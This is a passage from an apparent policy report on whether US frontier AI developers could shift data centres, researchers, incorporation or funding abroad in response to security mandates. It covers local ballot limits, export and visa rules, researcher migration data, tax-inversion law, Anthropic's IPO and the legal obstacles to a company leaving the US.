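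Hinojosa's moratorium may be narrower than it sounded. Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* reports that she does not think she can stop approved projects. A bill backed by a majority of the state senate would set rules on cooling, water and grid use from September 2027. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites the research firm Modo Energy's count of 25 gigawatts of projects under construction in Texas and another 4.6 gigawatts with permits. A further 90 gigawatts are only announced or under study. The queue for grid connections reached 474 gigawatts, about five times the Texas grid's peak demand, so developers will never build most of it. The 25 gigawatts under construction still exceed the 21 gigawatts that Europe 2031 projects as Europe's share of AI capacity in 2031, though the Texas figure may include data centres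 for other purposes.

Local voters chose to limit data centres almost everywhere the question was on the ballot on 3 November. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 measures in ten states, 40 of which went in favour of limits, though other trackers' counts differ slightly. The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) overstates the result, as the article counts at least six places that banned construction outright. Many of the measures cap a site's power, typically at 25 megawatts, or pause approvals for 180 days. One in Kansas bans the data centres that use the most water for ten years. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and The National Law Review expects their owners to benefit because new competitors will find it harder to build.

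A 25-megawatt cap rules out a frontier training site as surely as a ban, but it applies in one town, so the developer can go to the next county or another state. A federal security mandate would remove that option. If several large states copied Texas, the difference between state and local limits and a federal mandate would narrow.

For now, the power grid and voters probably matter more than security costs. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-notice compute in the third quarter. If a fifth of that was a premium for getting it quickly, the shortage cost the company about $1 billion that quarter, or $4 billion at a yearly rate. The earlier rough estimate for a moderate security mandate was $2.3 billion a year. Both figures depend on guesses, but the shortage is already costing money and the mandate does not yet exist.

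The American share of new compute is rising, but chips delivered in early 2026 went to sites that companies had planned long before the votes, so any slowdown the votes cause would not show up until 2027 or 2028. By then a federal security law might also be in force, and it would be hard to tell whether the law or the votes had led a company to build a new training cluster in Norway.

The pressures could also reinforce each other. If only a few buildings can meet a strict standard for protecting model weights, and towns refuse to allow new ones, complying with the standard would cost much more than the equipment it requires.

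### What could move by the end of 2028

A developer could move computing work abroad most quickly by signing a new rental contract. Within months, it could move routine experiments and smaller training runs to foreign data centres that its cloud supplier already operates. Within two years, it could probably do a full frontier training run abroad if it reserved the chips early and chose a site that already has power.

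Most American training could not move abroad in that time. For the United States to hold only half of the world's AI compute by the end of 2028, other countries would have to receive about 54 per cent of all new compute over the two years, assuming the growth rate above. They received 22 per cent in the first half of 2026, including China's share. They would need enough powered buildings to more than double their share of a supply that is growing 2.5-fold a year, and a large site not yet begun would probably not be ready by then. Moving existing chips would also require powered buildings at the destination, and exporting them to many countries requires a licence.

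An American-owned site abroad is not subject to state laws on permits and water, or to security rules that apply only to sites in the United States. Rules that apply to the company or the model still cover it, and the conditions on its chip licence apply wherever the chips are. The company must also follow the host country's law, so it may have more rules to follow than it had at home.

American control is weakest when the data center's owner and operator are foreign and the American developer is only a tenant. Washington could still order the developer to stop training there and refuse to license more chips, but it couldn't inspect the building without the host country's consent or require the operator's staff to pass an American background check.

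## Whether researchers would leave

Moving a training cluster abroad takes years, but a researcher can start a job in London or Beijing within months. Security rules also affect researchers directly, because anyone who works on a model could help someone steal it.

### How security rules affect staff

In vetting, an employer or government agency checks a person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct before granting access, and often again later. Citizenship limits bar people from certain work based on their nationality. Compartmentalization means researchers see only the code and results they need for their own task. Travel rules may require staff to report foreign trips and leave work laptops at home. Publication rules may let security officers delay or stop a paper.

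Compartmentalizing research slows everyone down, Americans included, because researchers make much of their progress by hearing what other teams have tried. Publication limits hurt young researchers most, because outsiders judge them by their papers, though frontier developers already keep many of their methods secret. Citizenship limits affect fewer people, but the researchers they bar cannot comply, as they could with a questionnaire, and have to change jobs.

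### Deemed exports

American law already contains a limit of this kind. Under the Commerce Department's export rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. Suppose the department requires a licence for a model's weights, and an engineer in San Francisco, a Chinese citizen on a work visa, wants to open the file. Her employer has to work through these steps:

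1. Check whether the department controls the item. Here it does, by assumption, though no general rule now controls model weights.
2. Check the engineer's status. Citizens, permanent residents (green card holders) and recognised refugees are not foreign persons under the rule, but a visa holder is.
3. Decide whether she would receive controlled technology. Reading the file at her desk counts, as would having a colleague explain its contents to her.
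4. Identify the country. The department goes by her most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so this is an export to China. If she had since become a Canadian citizen, it would be an export to Canada.
5. Look for an exception. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that existing exceptions cover some technology for nationals of partner countries, but that no comparable one covers Chinese nationals.
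6. Apply for a licence. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé. The employer must keep her away from the file until the department decides.

If she opens the file without a licence, her employer has broken export law even though the file never left California.

AI models can produce controlled information on demand, so a foreign employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon may receive answers that are themselves controlled. Most companies only need to log who opened which file, but Just Security says AI developers should log their staff's prompts and the models' answers. The State Department's arms rules, ITAR, are stricter. The department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals, so a developer may have to keep them off some weapons tests.

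The June directive against Anthropic, which the Commerce Department lifted within the month, went further by restricting access to the models themselves. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The letter's wording affects whether employees with green cards were covered, and sources report it differently. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes it as suspending access by foreign nationals, which in ordinary English includes green card holders. Just Security describes it as covering "foreign persons", which in export law excludes them.

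### How many leading researchers come from abroad

*Voices of Innovation*, by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the most detailed count. CSET listed the top 100 AI researchers at American institutions between 2010 and 2021 by papers, by citations and by an index combining the two. The lists overlapped, leaving 217 people, of whom 70 per cent were born or educated abroad. China was the most common origin, with 50 researchers, followed by India with 14.

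A second method uses the country of first degree as a stand-in for the origin of authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) applied it to the 2022 conference and found that 75 per cent of the top researchers at American institutions had American or Chinese first degrees. VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI* splits that figure into 38 per cent Chinese and 37 per cent American, so about 63 per cent had first degrees from outside the United States.

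The 72 per cent figure in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) covers elite AI researchers working inside and outside the United States, so it does not measure the make-up of American laboratories.

The two American counts differ partly because they define foreigners differently. CSET counts an American who took a doctorate in Britain as foreign, while MacroPolo does not count someone who came from China at ten and went to college in Ohio. Neither counted by citizenship, which the law usually depends on. Most of the researchers CSET counted were late in their careers or retired, so many have probably become citizens or permanent residents, and the deemed export rule would not apply to them. It would mostly affect younger staff on visas.

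Neither count specifically covers the staff of frontier developers. About three-quarters of CSET's researchers worked mainly at universities, and a conference count misses anyone whose employer doesn't let them publish.

### Researchers who leave

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 authors from the 2019 NeurIPS conference who had first degrees from China and worked at American institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. American institutions therefore lost a little over 2 per cent of the group a year, during a period of visa delays, collapsed espionage cases and a pandemic. With only 100 people in the sample, the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 92 per cent.

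Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. The ten who went to China included two founders and two leaders at large technology companies. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. The number of departures understates the loss, since one person can help a foreign rival a great deal.

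CSET found the same share in a different group, with 87 per cent of the foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers it studied still affiliated with an American institution in September 2022. Chinese science and engineering graduates in general are leaving somewhat more often than they did. According to *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, more than 90 per cent of those who earned American doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later. The share for more recent graduates was about 83 per cent in 2023.

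Some scientists are leaving the US for reasons unrelated to security. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Meet the researchers leaving the U.S. over Trump's funding cuts* describes a fisheries scientist who moved from California to Finland after delays to federal grants, and two biologists who left for Australia. It also mentions Omar Yaghi, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, who left Berkeley this year to direct an AI laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to the article, nobody can quantify the overall change. Frontier developers pay their researchers with investors' and customers' money, so cuts in federal grants give their staff no direct reason to leave. The cuts could still reduce the supply of future staff, because major research universities accepted 15 per cent fewer doctoral applicants for autumn 2026 than a year earlier.

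### What holds them in place

Pay is the most obvious attraction. Kraus notes that companies have offered top researchers packages worth more than $100 million. But Damien Ma, who directs Carnegie China, a branch of the Carnegie Endowment think tank, says Chinese pay has come fairly close to Silicon Valley's.

Comparable colleagues would be hard to find abroad. Ten institutions employed 62 per cent of the leading researchers CSET identified, and Google and Microsoft together employed about a quarter. Someone who leaves one of these employers can find another nearby. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and most of it is in the United States. A researcher who moved to a country without a frontier developer would earn less and have to work on smaller models.

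A researcher may have family reasons both to stay in the United States, such as a partner's job or children in school, and to leave, such as ageing parents in Shanghai or Bangalore.

Immigration status can also keep researchers in the country or push them out. Indian and Chinese applicants can wait many years for a green card, and few want to give up near the end of the queue. But workers on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled employees, generally have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their job, so a rule that ended their jobs by barring them from frontier work could push them out. The high stay rates come from a period when researchers could keep doing their work, so they are a poor guide to what would happen under a ban.

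### Researchers who never come

The evidence on new arrivals is less favourable to the United States. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), by Ma and Binyi Yang, repeats the conference study with authors from 2025. According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, the share of these researchers working in China rose from 27.1 per cent in 2022 to 40.6 per cent, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 per cent. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), a Greek account of the study, reports a sample of 10,280 people, about 40 per cent of the authors.

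The table follows the authors with Chinese first degrees. Its last column for 2022 and 2025 is a calculation from the other published shares.

| Conference | Chinese-educated share of all authors | Of these, working in China | Of these, working in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 37% | 56% |
| 2022 | 46–47% | 57% | about 34–38% |
| 2025 | 57% | 69% | about 25% |

The figures for 2022 are ranges because published accounts differ slightly. Sheehan and Zhuang put the American share of all authors at 42 per cent, while the newer study's figure is 46.4 per cent.

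About half of the rise in China's share since 2022 came from growth in the number of Chinese-educated authors, and the other half from more of them working in China. The American share fell, but American institutions almost certainly had more of these researchers in 2025 than in 2022, because the conference accepted roughly twice as many papers in 2025 as the 2,671 it accepted in 2022. InfoCom reports that the Chinese-educated share of researchers in the United States rose by four percentage points.

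It is hard to tell how much security policy contributed to this shift. The United States has for years refused visas to some Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions linked to China's military, which is probably the closest example of a security rule that keeps AI researchers out. But Ma describes both a push from the United States and a pull from China's industry, which he calls "formidable," according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026).

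India offers a rough comparison because the military-ties restrictions did not apply to Indians. MacroPolo found that nearly all top Indian-educated researchers worked abroad in 2019, but that a fifth had stayed in India by 2022. The equivalent share for China also rose by 20 points over those years, from 37 to 57 per cent. Pandemic travel rules and growing domestic industries affected both countries and may explain most of the early change.

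DeepSeek shows that a company can do a lot with researchers who never left China. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, studied the 356 people who wrote the company's seven main papers and found that more than half had never held a position outside China. Most of those who trained in the United States had returned. A sample from a Chinese company's papers will contain many returnees, so their return is weak evidence of how many Chinese researchers go home.

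Other measures could deter students before they apply. Kraus cites a survey about a proposal to cap student visas at four years, less time than most doctorates take. Among international students who planned to finish a doctorate and stay, 18 per cent said they would definitely not have come if the cap had been in place, and another 31 per cent said probably not. People often say they would leave or stay away and then do neither, so these figures are probably an upper limit.

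Researchers whom the United States shuts out won't necessarily go to China. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2025, only one person in China had made the opposite move, despite a new visa and generous grants. Indian or German researchers would more likely go to Britain or Canada, or stay at home. The United States would then lose their work without a hostile state gaining it.

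### Work that moves to another office

A company that can't bring an engineer to California can employ the same engineer in Toronto. Glennon (2024), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, measured how often American multinationals did this when H-1B visas became scarce. The annual limit for most employers fell from 195,000 to 65,000 for 2004. She compared companies that had relied heavily on the visas with those that had not. She also used later years in which a lottery decided which companies got fewer visas than they sought.

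Companies that were refused visas hired more people at their foreign affiliates, above all in Canada, India and China. Multinationals added about 0.4 jobs abroad for each visa refused, and the most globalised added about 0.9. By the earlier definition, the leakage rate is 40 per cent, rising to 90 per cent for the companies that most resemble today's largest AI developers. This is the strongest evidence in this field that restrictions on people move work abroad, and the shift did not require any company to move its headquarters.

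President Trump added a $100,000 fee for new H-1B petitions in September 2025, initially for 12 months. Kraus noted that November that the fee had loopholes and faced legal challenges. A developer that sponsored 200 people would pay $20 million, about 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That is too little to make a frontier developer move abroad, though the fee would be a burden for a start-up or a university laboratory. The cap on visas matters more to a rich company. Employers submit hundreds of thousands of registrations for 85,000 places, including 20,000 for holders of American graduate degrees, and paying more could not secure a place in the random lottery that Kraus describes.

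Whether a foreign office helps depends on the rule. Opening one avoids visa limits and fees, and any vetting duty that applies only in the United States. But sending controlled weights to a London office is an ordinary export, and a rule like the June directive covers foreign staff wherever they work. In the earlier inequality, f is close to 0 for a visa rule and close to 1 for an export control on access.

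Foreign offices create their own security risk. A developer can limit copying when London staff work on weights stored in Texas, but it can't easily run American background checks on people who have never lived in the United States. A visa restriction adopted for security reasons could therefore put the same people where American agencies know less about them.

### Vetting or exclusion

Just Security proposes that the government publish a standard for vetting foreign staff and match the checks to what each person can access. The standard would build on technology control plans, the written procedures that chip makers, defence contractors and universities already use to manage deemed exports. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government blacklists. Those who query unreleased models or run weapons and hacking tests would face a review of their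 foreign contacts, such as regular travel, business ties or dealings with officials. The few who could copy raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would need something close to a security clearance, with continuing checks.

A hypothetical developer illustrates the benefit of such tiers. Of its 5,000 employees, 1,500 are foreign and 60 can copy the weights. If the share of foreigners is the same in that group as in the whole company, 18 of the 60 are foreign. A ban on foreign access would cut 1,500 people off from their work, while vetting the 60 would cover everyone who can copy the weights, including the 42 Americans.

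Supporters of tighter limits reply that weights are not the only secret. According to the Indian business newspaper Mint, Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, argues that a spy gains a good deal just by learning what a company is working on and who its partners are. This is the best argument for broad limits, because many more people know the training methods than can copy the weights, and a researcher can carry an idea out in memory. Kremer calls for stronger federal oversight. According to Just Security, administration officials went further before June and suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models, but dropped the idea after industry objected.

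Mint cites two insider cases. A former Google engineer was convicted in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. No court has yet ruled on that allegation. He was a permanent resident, so neither the deemed export rule nor a vetting scheme limited to legally defined foreign persons would have applied to him. Barring all non-citizens would have kept him out, but vetting everyone with sensitive access might have done so too, and would also cover Americans.

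Two cases are weak evidence of how common insider theft is, since companies may never notice a careful thief, but they do show that it happens at the leading developers. Kraus answers that China is already close behind and can gain only so much by copying. This argument is weaker whenever an American model is well ahead.

The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, argues that exclusion by nationality would shrink American research and speed up China's. Some researchers have felt targeted before. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage in which several cases against academics collapsed. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42 per cent of Chinese university researchers said they felt the government had racially profiled them. In 2024 the National Academies, which advise the American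 government on science, recommended further steps to undo the programme's lingering effects.

State disclosure rules also complicate vetting. California requires employers who hire an outside investigator to tell applicants what the inquiry covers and let them request the report. A witness from the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that companies can't sensibly show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government hold the sensitive findings and send the employer only a recommendation, or that Congress override the state procedures for a narrow set of jobs. Either change would protect sources but leave a rejected researcher unable to see or answer the evidence, which could revive the fears that followed the China Initiative.

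Licensing delays could also undo much of the benefit of careful vetting. American satellite makers lost far more sales to delays than to refusals. A developer that has to keep a Chinese engineer off a project for six months may decide not to hire another, even if every license application succeeds.

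## Moving a company's legal home and its sources of capital

A developer could also move its legal home abroad while its researchers and data centres stay where they are. Companies in other industries have often done this, and it costs far less than moving a laboratory, but it would free an AI developer from very few security rules.

### Four ties between a company and a country

A company's place of incorporation is the country or state whose law created it and governs its shareholders' votes and directors' duties. The headquarters is where senior managers work. A stock listing puts the company under the disclosure rules of the exchange and its regulator. Tax residence decides which country can tax the company as one of its own. The United States bases tax residence on incorporation alone, while Britain also counts a foreign company as resident if its directors run it from Britain.

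A company's place of incorporation, main office and stock listing can be in different countries. Arm, the British chip designer, is based in Cambridge, but its shares trade on Nasdaq in New York. Anthropic has all three in the United States. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the document companies file before selling shares to the American public, lists Delaware as its place of incorporation, San Francisco as its main office and Nasdaq as its exchange. Incorporation in Delaware also makes it an American company for tax purposes.

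Most security rules depend on none of the four. A developer with an Irish parent company and a laboratory in San Francisco would still be subject to the EU's AI Act, American export controls and, if it passed, the FRONTIER Act, so f in the earlier inequality is close to 1. A new Irish parent could add to the developer's obligations, because sending controlled weights to it would be an export.

### What reincorporating would take

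An American company usually reincorporates abroad by placing a new foreign company above itself. Its shareholders swap their shares for shares in the new parent through a merger. Under Delaware law, the board and the holders of a majority of the votes must approve the merger.

At most listed companies, directors who wanted to move the legal home would have to persuade fund managers. At Anthropic, a single share held jointly by the seven founders carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. The founders and the directors elected by the trust could together approve or block a move against the wishes of every outside investor.

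The next obstacle is section 7874 of the tax code, which Congress passed in 2004. It targets inversions, in which an American company becomes the subsidiary of a foreign parent owned largely by the American company's shareholders. According to PolicyRisk's *Rules relating to expatriated entities and their foreign parents*, the section applies if the American company's former shareholders hold at least 60 per cent of the new parent and the group does little business in the parent's country. If they hold 80 per cent or more, the United States taxes the parent as an American company.

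Suppose an American developer worth $85 billion, which does almost all of its work in the United States, merges with an Irish software company worth $15 billion under a new Irish parent. The developer's shareholders would own 85 per cent of the parent. Because that is above 80 per cent, the parent would be taxed as an American company. To get below 80 per cent, the developer would need a foreign partner worth more than $21.25 billion, and to get below 60 per cent, one worth more than about $56.7 billion.

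The table also includes a company worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's value when it went public, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026).

| Share kept by the American company's owners | Tax result | Foreign partner, $85 billion company | Foreign partner, $1.5 trillion company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | Parent taxed as American | None, or worth up to $21.25 billion | None, or worth up to $375 billion |
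| 60% to just under 80% | Parent foreign, with ten years of restrictions | Up to $56.7 billion | Up to $1 trillion |
| Under 60% | Section 7874 does not apply | Over $56.7 billion | Over $1 trillion |

Very few foreign companies are worth $375 billion, let alone $1 trillion. A Gulf fund could not fix the ratio by buying new shares in the parent, because the rules generally ignore shares that investors buy for cash as part of the deal.

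The option in the middle row is expensive for a developer that also wants to move its technology. When an American company transfers intangible assets such as weights, code and patents to a foreign affiliate, the transfer is taxed much like a sale, either at once or over several years. Most of the price is taxable gain because the company has already deducted its research costs. At the 21 per cent federal rate, the tax on moving $100 billion of such assets would be about $21 billion.

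In the middle row, the company can't use past losses to reduce the tax on its gain. PolicyRisk explains that for ten years its taxable income must be at least as large as the gain from the inversion. Without this rule, large past losses could cancel up to 80 per cent of the gain and cut the tax bill to $4.2 billion. Because a model loses value quickly, the company could avoid much of the tax by leaving its existing models in the United States and letting the foreign parent own the next ones. But the parent would have to pay for the know-how behind the new models.

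Shareholders would usually owe tax on the share swap as well, except in the top row, where the law treats the parent as American. Vedomosti's *Anthropic идет на биржу* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of the prospectus, reports that each founder had about 232 million to 245 million shares. Each founder's stake is worth $19 billion to $20 billion at the offering price. The founders have the deciding vote on a move, and if their shares had cost them almost nothing, a taxable swap would leave each of them owing more than $4.5 billion in federal tax without any cash from the deal.

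The anti-inversion rules exempt mergers where the combined companies have substantial business in the new parent's country, according to August's *Corporate Expatriation Transactions and the Anti-Inversion Rules* (2014). The regulations described in The Tax Adviser's *IRS Issues Regulations on “Expatriated Entities” Under Sec. 7874* (2012) compare business there with that of the whole group. The threshold is 25 per cent of the group's employees, pay, assets and income. To qualify, Anthropic would need about 1,300 of its 5,300 employees in one foreign country, along with a quarter of its pay, assets and income. The tax code is therefore stricter on a move that exists only on paper than on one that takes a quarter of the company abroad, though the second would worry security officials far more.

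Federal agencies generally can't award contracts to inverted companies, and this ban also starts at 80 per cent. The hypothetical developer would still owe American tax and would lose its federal business. Anthropic would lose little. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government contracts bring in less than 1 per cent of its revenue, and that in February the president ordered agencies to stop using its models. The satellite makers had much more to lose because they relied on defence orders.

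The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, can also review the security risks of a deal that gives foreigners control of an American business. CFIUS would probably not treat a parent as foreign if Americans owned most of its shares, so a move made only on paper might escape review. To avoid the tax rule in section 7874, however, the developer would have to merge with a foreign partner large enough to take 40 per cent of the company, which would make a review far more likely.

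### The wave of tax inversions

American companies have changed their legal home when it saved them money. Around 2000, several large manufacturers, including Tyco and Ingersoll-Rand, put themselves under parent companies in Bermuda. The 2004 law stopped the simplest versions of this, but companies could still move by merging with a smaller foreign company and keeping their old shareholders' stake under 80 per cent. Eaton, an Ohio maker of electrical equipment, became Irish in 2012 by buying Cooper Industries. Medtronic, a Minnesota maker of medical devices, did the same in 2015 by buying Covidien, and its old shareholders kept about 70 per cent of the combined company.

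The reward was large, because the American corporate tax rate was 35 per cent and Ireland's was 12.5 per cent.

The Treasury tightened the rules in stages. Pfizer planned a $160 billion merger with Allergan that would have left Pfizer's shareholders with 56 per cent of an Irish company, below the 60 per cent threshold. In April 2016 the Treasury stopped counting shares that a foreign partner had recently issued to buy American companies. Allergan had issued many such shares, and the two companies called off the deal two days later. Congress then cut the corporate tax rate to 21 per cent at the end of 2017, and inversions nearly stopped. Since the rules tightened shortly before the tax cut, it is hard to say which did more to end the wave. Ireland now charges large groups 15 per cent, so the gap between the American and Irish rates has shrunk from 22.5 points to 6.

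Offices and staff mostly stayed in the United States. Eaton's managers still worked near Cleveland and Medtronic's near Minneapolis, and Pfizer had planned to keep its operational headquarters in New York. However, the economist Nirupama Rao found in 2015 that inverted companies later had a growing share of their employees and investment abroad, compared with similar companies. Moving a company's legal home may therefore lead to a gradual shift of its operations abroad, though companies that invert may already have been planning to grow overseas.

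These companies moved their legal home because the tax they wanted to avoid depended on where they were incorporated. A security rule would create the same incentive only if it also depended on the place of incorporation.

### Who owns and funds the developers

American AI companies received $285.9 billion in private investment in 2025, about four-fifths of the world total, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 index. Chinese companies received $12.4 billion, excluding much of the money from Chinese state funds. The index assigns investment to the company's country, not the investor's, so a Singaporean fund's money in Anthropic counts as American. The American total is therefore better evidence of where developers are than of who could fund them elsewhere.

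An AI company's largest shareholders are often its suppliers too. Amazon owns 14.7 per cent of Anthropic after its IPO and Google owns 13.7 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon's stake would rise to 23.8 per cent if it converted all its notes. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023 and promised up to $20 billion more. Neither company's shares carry votes.

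Google, Amazon and Microsoft have influence over Anthropic because they supply its compute. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies sell competing models and could favour their own products. They also run data centres abroad, so the contracts tie Anthropic more closely to American companies than to sites in the United States.

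OpenAI has similar ties to Microsoft, which held about 27 per cent of it when it restructured in October 2025. OpenAI also agreed then to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Google and Meta pay for their AI research mainly out of their own profits and need outside investors much less.

### Anthropic's public offering

Anthropic completed its initial public offering on 20 November, a day after its shares began trading on Nasdaq (Anthropic, 2026). Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. The initial public offering was the largest on record, ahead of SpaceX's in June.

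Buyers knew about the regulatory risk. Hürriyet Daily News mentions worries about a crackdown by the new Democratic Congress, yet the price was above the advertised range of $70 to $78. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026), investors reportedly ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, though they often ask for more than they expect to get.

Anthropic's prospectus, as summarized by Zhou, says that the deemed export rules may apply to some of the company's technology, and warns that restrictions like those of June could return, last longer or cover more models. Anthropic also admits that its export compliance has not always worked and that it has reported its own breaches.

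*Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its policy positions could provoke "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Anthropic had 219 H-1B workers approved between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. A federal judge has blocked the $100,000 visa fee, and the administration has proposed a new one of $103,265. Its plan to end the 60-day grace period for workers who lose their jobs could do more harm, because those workers might have to leave the country at once.

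Anthropic chose to list on an American exchange five months after the Commerce Department forced it to shut off two models. This is decent evidence that a dispute with the federal government does not by itself drive a developer away. It is weaker evidence of how a developer would respond to a permanent security mandate, because the department had lifted the June restrictions by November.

### Whether foreign funds could take over

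Foreign investors already fund American developers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that GIC, one of Singapore's state funds, has invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic, about as much as the American fund Coatue. SoftBank of Japan had put roughly $30 billion into OpenAI by the end of 2025. GIC and SoftBank did not ask the companies to move, and a developer does not need to move to get their money.

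Replacing American investors altogether would be much harder. The big Gulf funds together invest very roughly $100 billion a year across all industries, while Anthropic raised $117.6 billion before fees from its offering and private placement. The funds could perhaps finance one frontier developer for a year by giving up nearly all their other investments, but they could not finance several every year, and the war with Iran has made the Gulf's own needs more pressing. Gulf funds would probably also want data centres at home in return, and those need American chip licences.

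Europe has savings but few investors who invest on this scale. Norway's state fund is worth around $2 trillion, but it owns small stakes in thousands of listed companies. Mistral, the leading French developer, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, then a record for a European AI developer. Anthropic's November total was nearly 60 times as much. Chinese money is hardly an option, partly because a Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 restricts giving certain data to investors with Chinese connections, according to Zhou.

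A developer with large cash reserves depends less on new investors. thezvi reports that Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, out of $141.1 billion it had raised. Adding the November proceeds gives about $249 billion, before fees and whatever it has spent since. That would pay for several years of research abroad if the company could move the money. But Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft almost exactly that amount under the contracts above, so little would be left for research abroad unless those three agreed to supply the compute there.

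American investors might still fund a developer with a foreign legal home. Medtronic's legal home is in Ireland, but its shares still trade in New York and American funds own many of them. The need for capital is therefore a weak barrier to moving only the legal home. It is a stronger barrier to actually leaving the country, because that would frighten investors who expect Washington to respond.

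### A second listing

A company can list its shares on a second exchange without changing where it is incorporated, runs its laboratories or pays taxes. It keeps all its security duties and must follow the disclosure rules of both exchanges. Britain offered Anthropic a dual listing, which would not have moved any of its researchers.

The benefits are also limited, because large investors can already buy shares in New York. Vedomosti reports that Anthropic's offering was open to buyers in Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Britain and several EU countries, without needing a local listing in any of them.

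A second listing can still give shareholders somewhere to trade if the first exchange expels the company. When Congress moved in 2020 to expel Chinese companies from American exchanges unless American inspectors could check their audits, JD.com and NetEase, two Chinese internet companies already on Nasdaq, added listings in Hong Kong. An American developer that feared a trading ban could list in London too, but the listing would not protect it from an export control order like the one in June.

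## How governments can block an exit or apply rules abroad

In the invented example, a 30 per cent chance that a government would block the move added $15 billion to the cost of leaving. The real chance may be much higher for an American developer that tried to leave openly, as Anders Woodruff argues in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a February 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

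Woodruff imagines a company that wants to escape American government pressure completely. Renting from Amazon in Norway would not be enough, because Washington can give orders to Amazon. The company would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it, and he expects it to fail for four reasons:

- Taking chips out of the country is an export, even if the company sells them to nobody, and the executive branch decides which exports need a licence.
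- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law, lets the president freeze assets and block transactions that involve foreigners. Almost any move abroad would include some.
- The company couldn't leave in secret. Smugglers usually move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier developer would have to move millions, with hundreds or thousands of staff in on the plan. Any bank, shipper or cloud provider that helped would also face legal trouble.
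- A company that abandoned its American assets would lose its lead, because it would have to replace its chips, banks and investors and couldn't legally take its models.

He also expects a fierce political reaction. He compares the announcement to Lockheed Martin moving to Canada, and thinks officials would fear other companies following. If he is right, developers can't use the threat of leaving to fend off regulation. In the invented example, increasing the chance of a block to 90 per cent raises the break-even compliance cost from $14 billion a year to $26 billion.

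### Chips

Moving chips abroad is an export under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes, but not every export needs a licence. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that companies previously needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any company with a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The interim rule that took effect on 19 November added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list. Britain, Canada, Japan and Norway are not on it, so an American developer could ship its chips to any of them without a licence.

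The government could close that route quickly. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November rule includes a way to add more countries. Congress has also exempted export control decisions from the usual public comment process and most court review.

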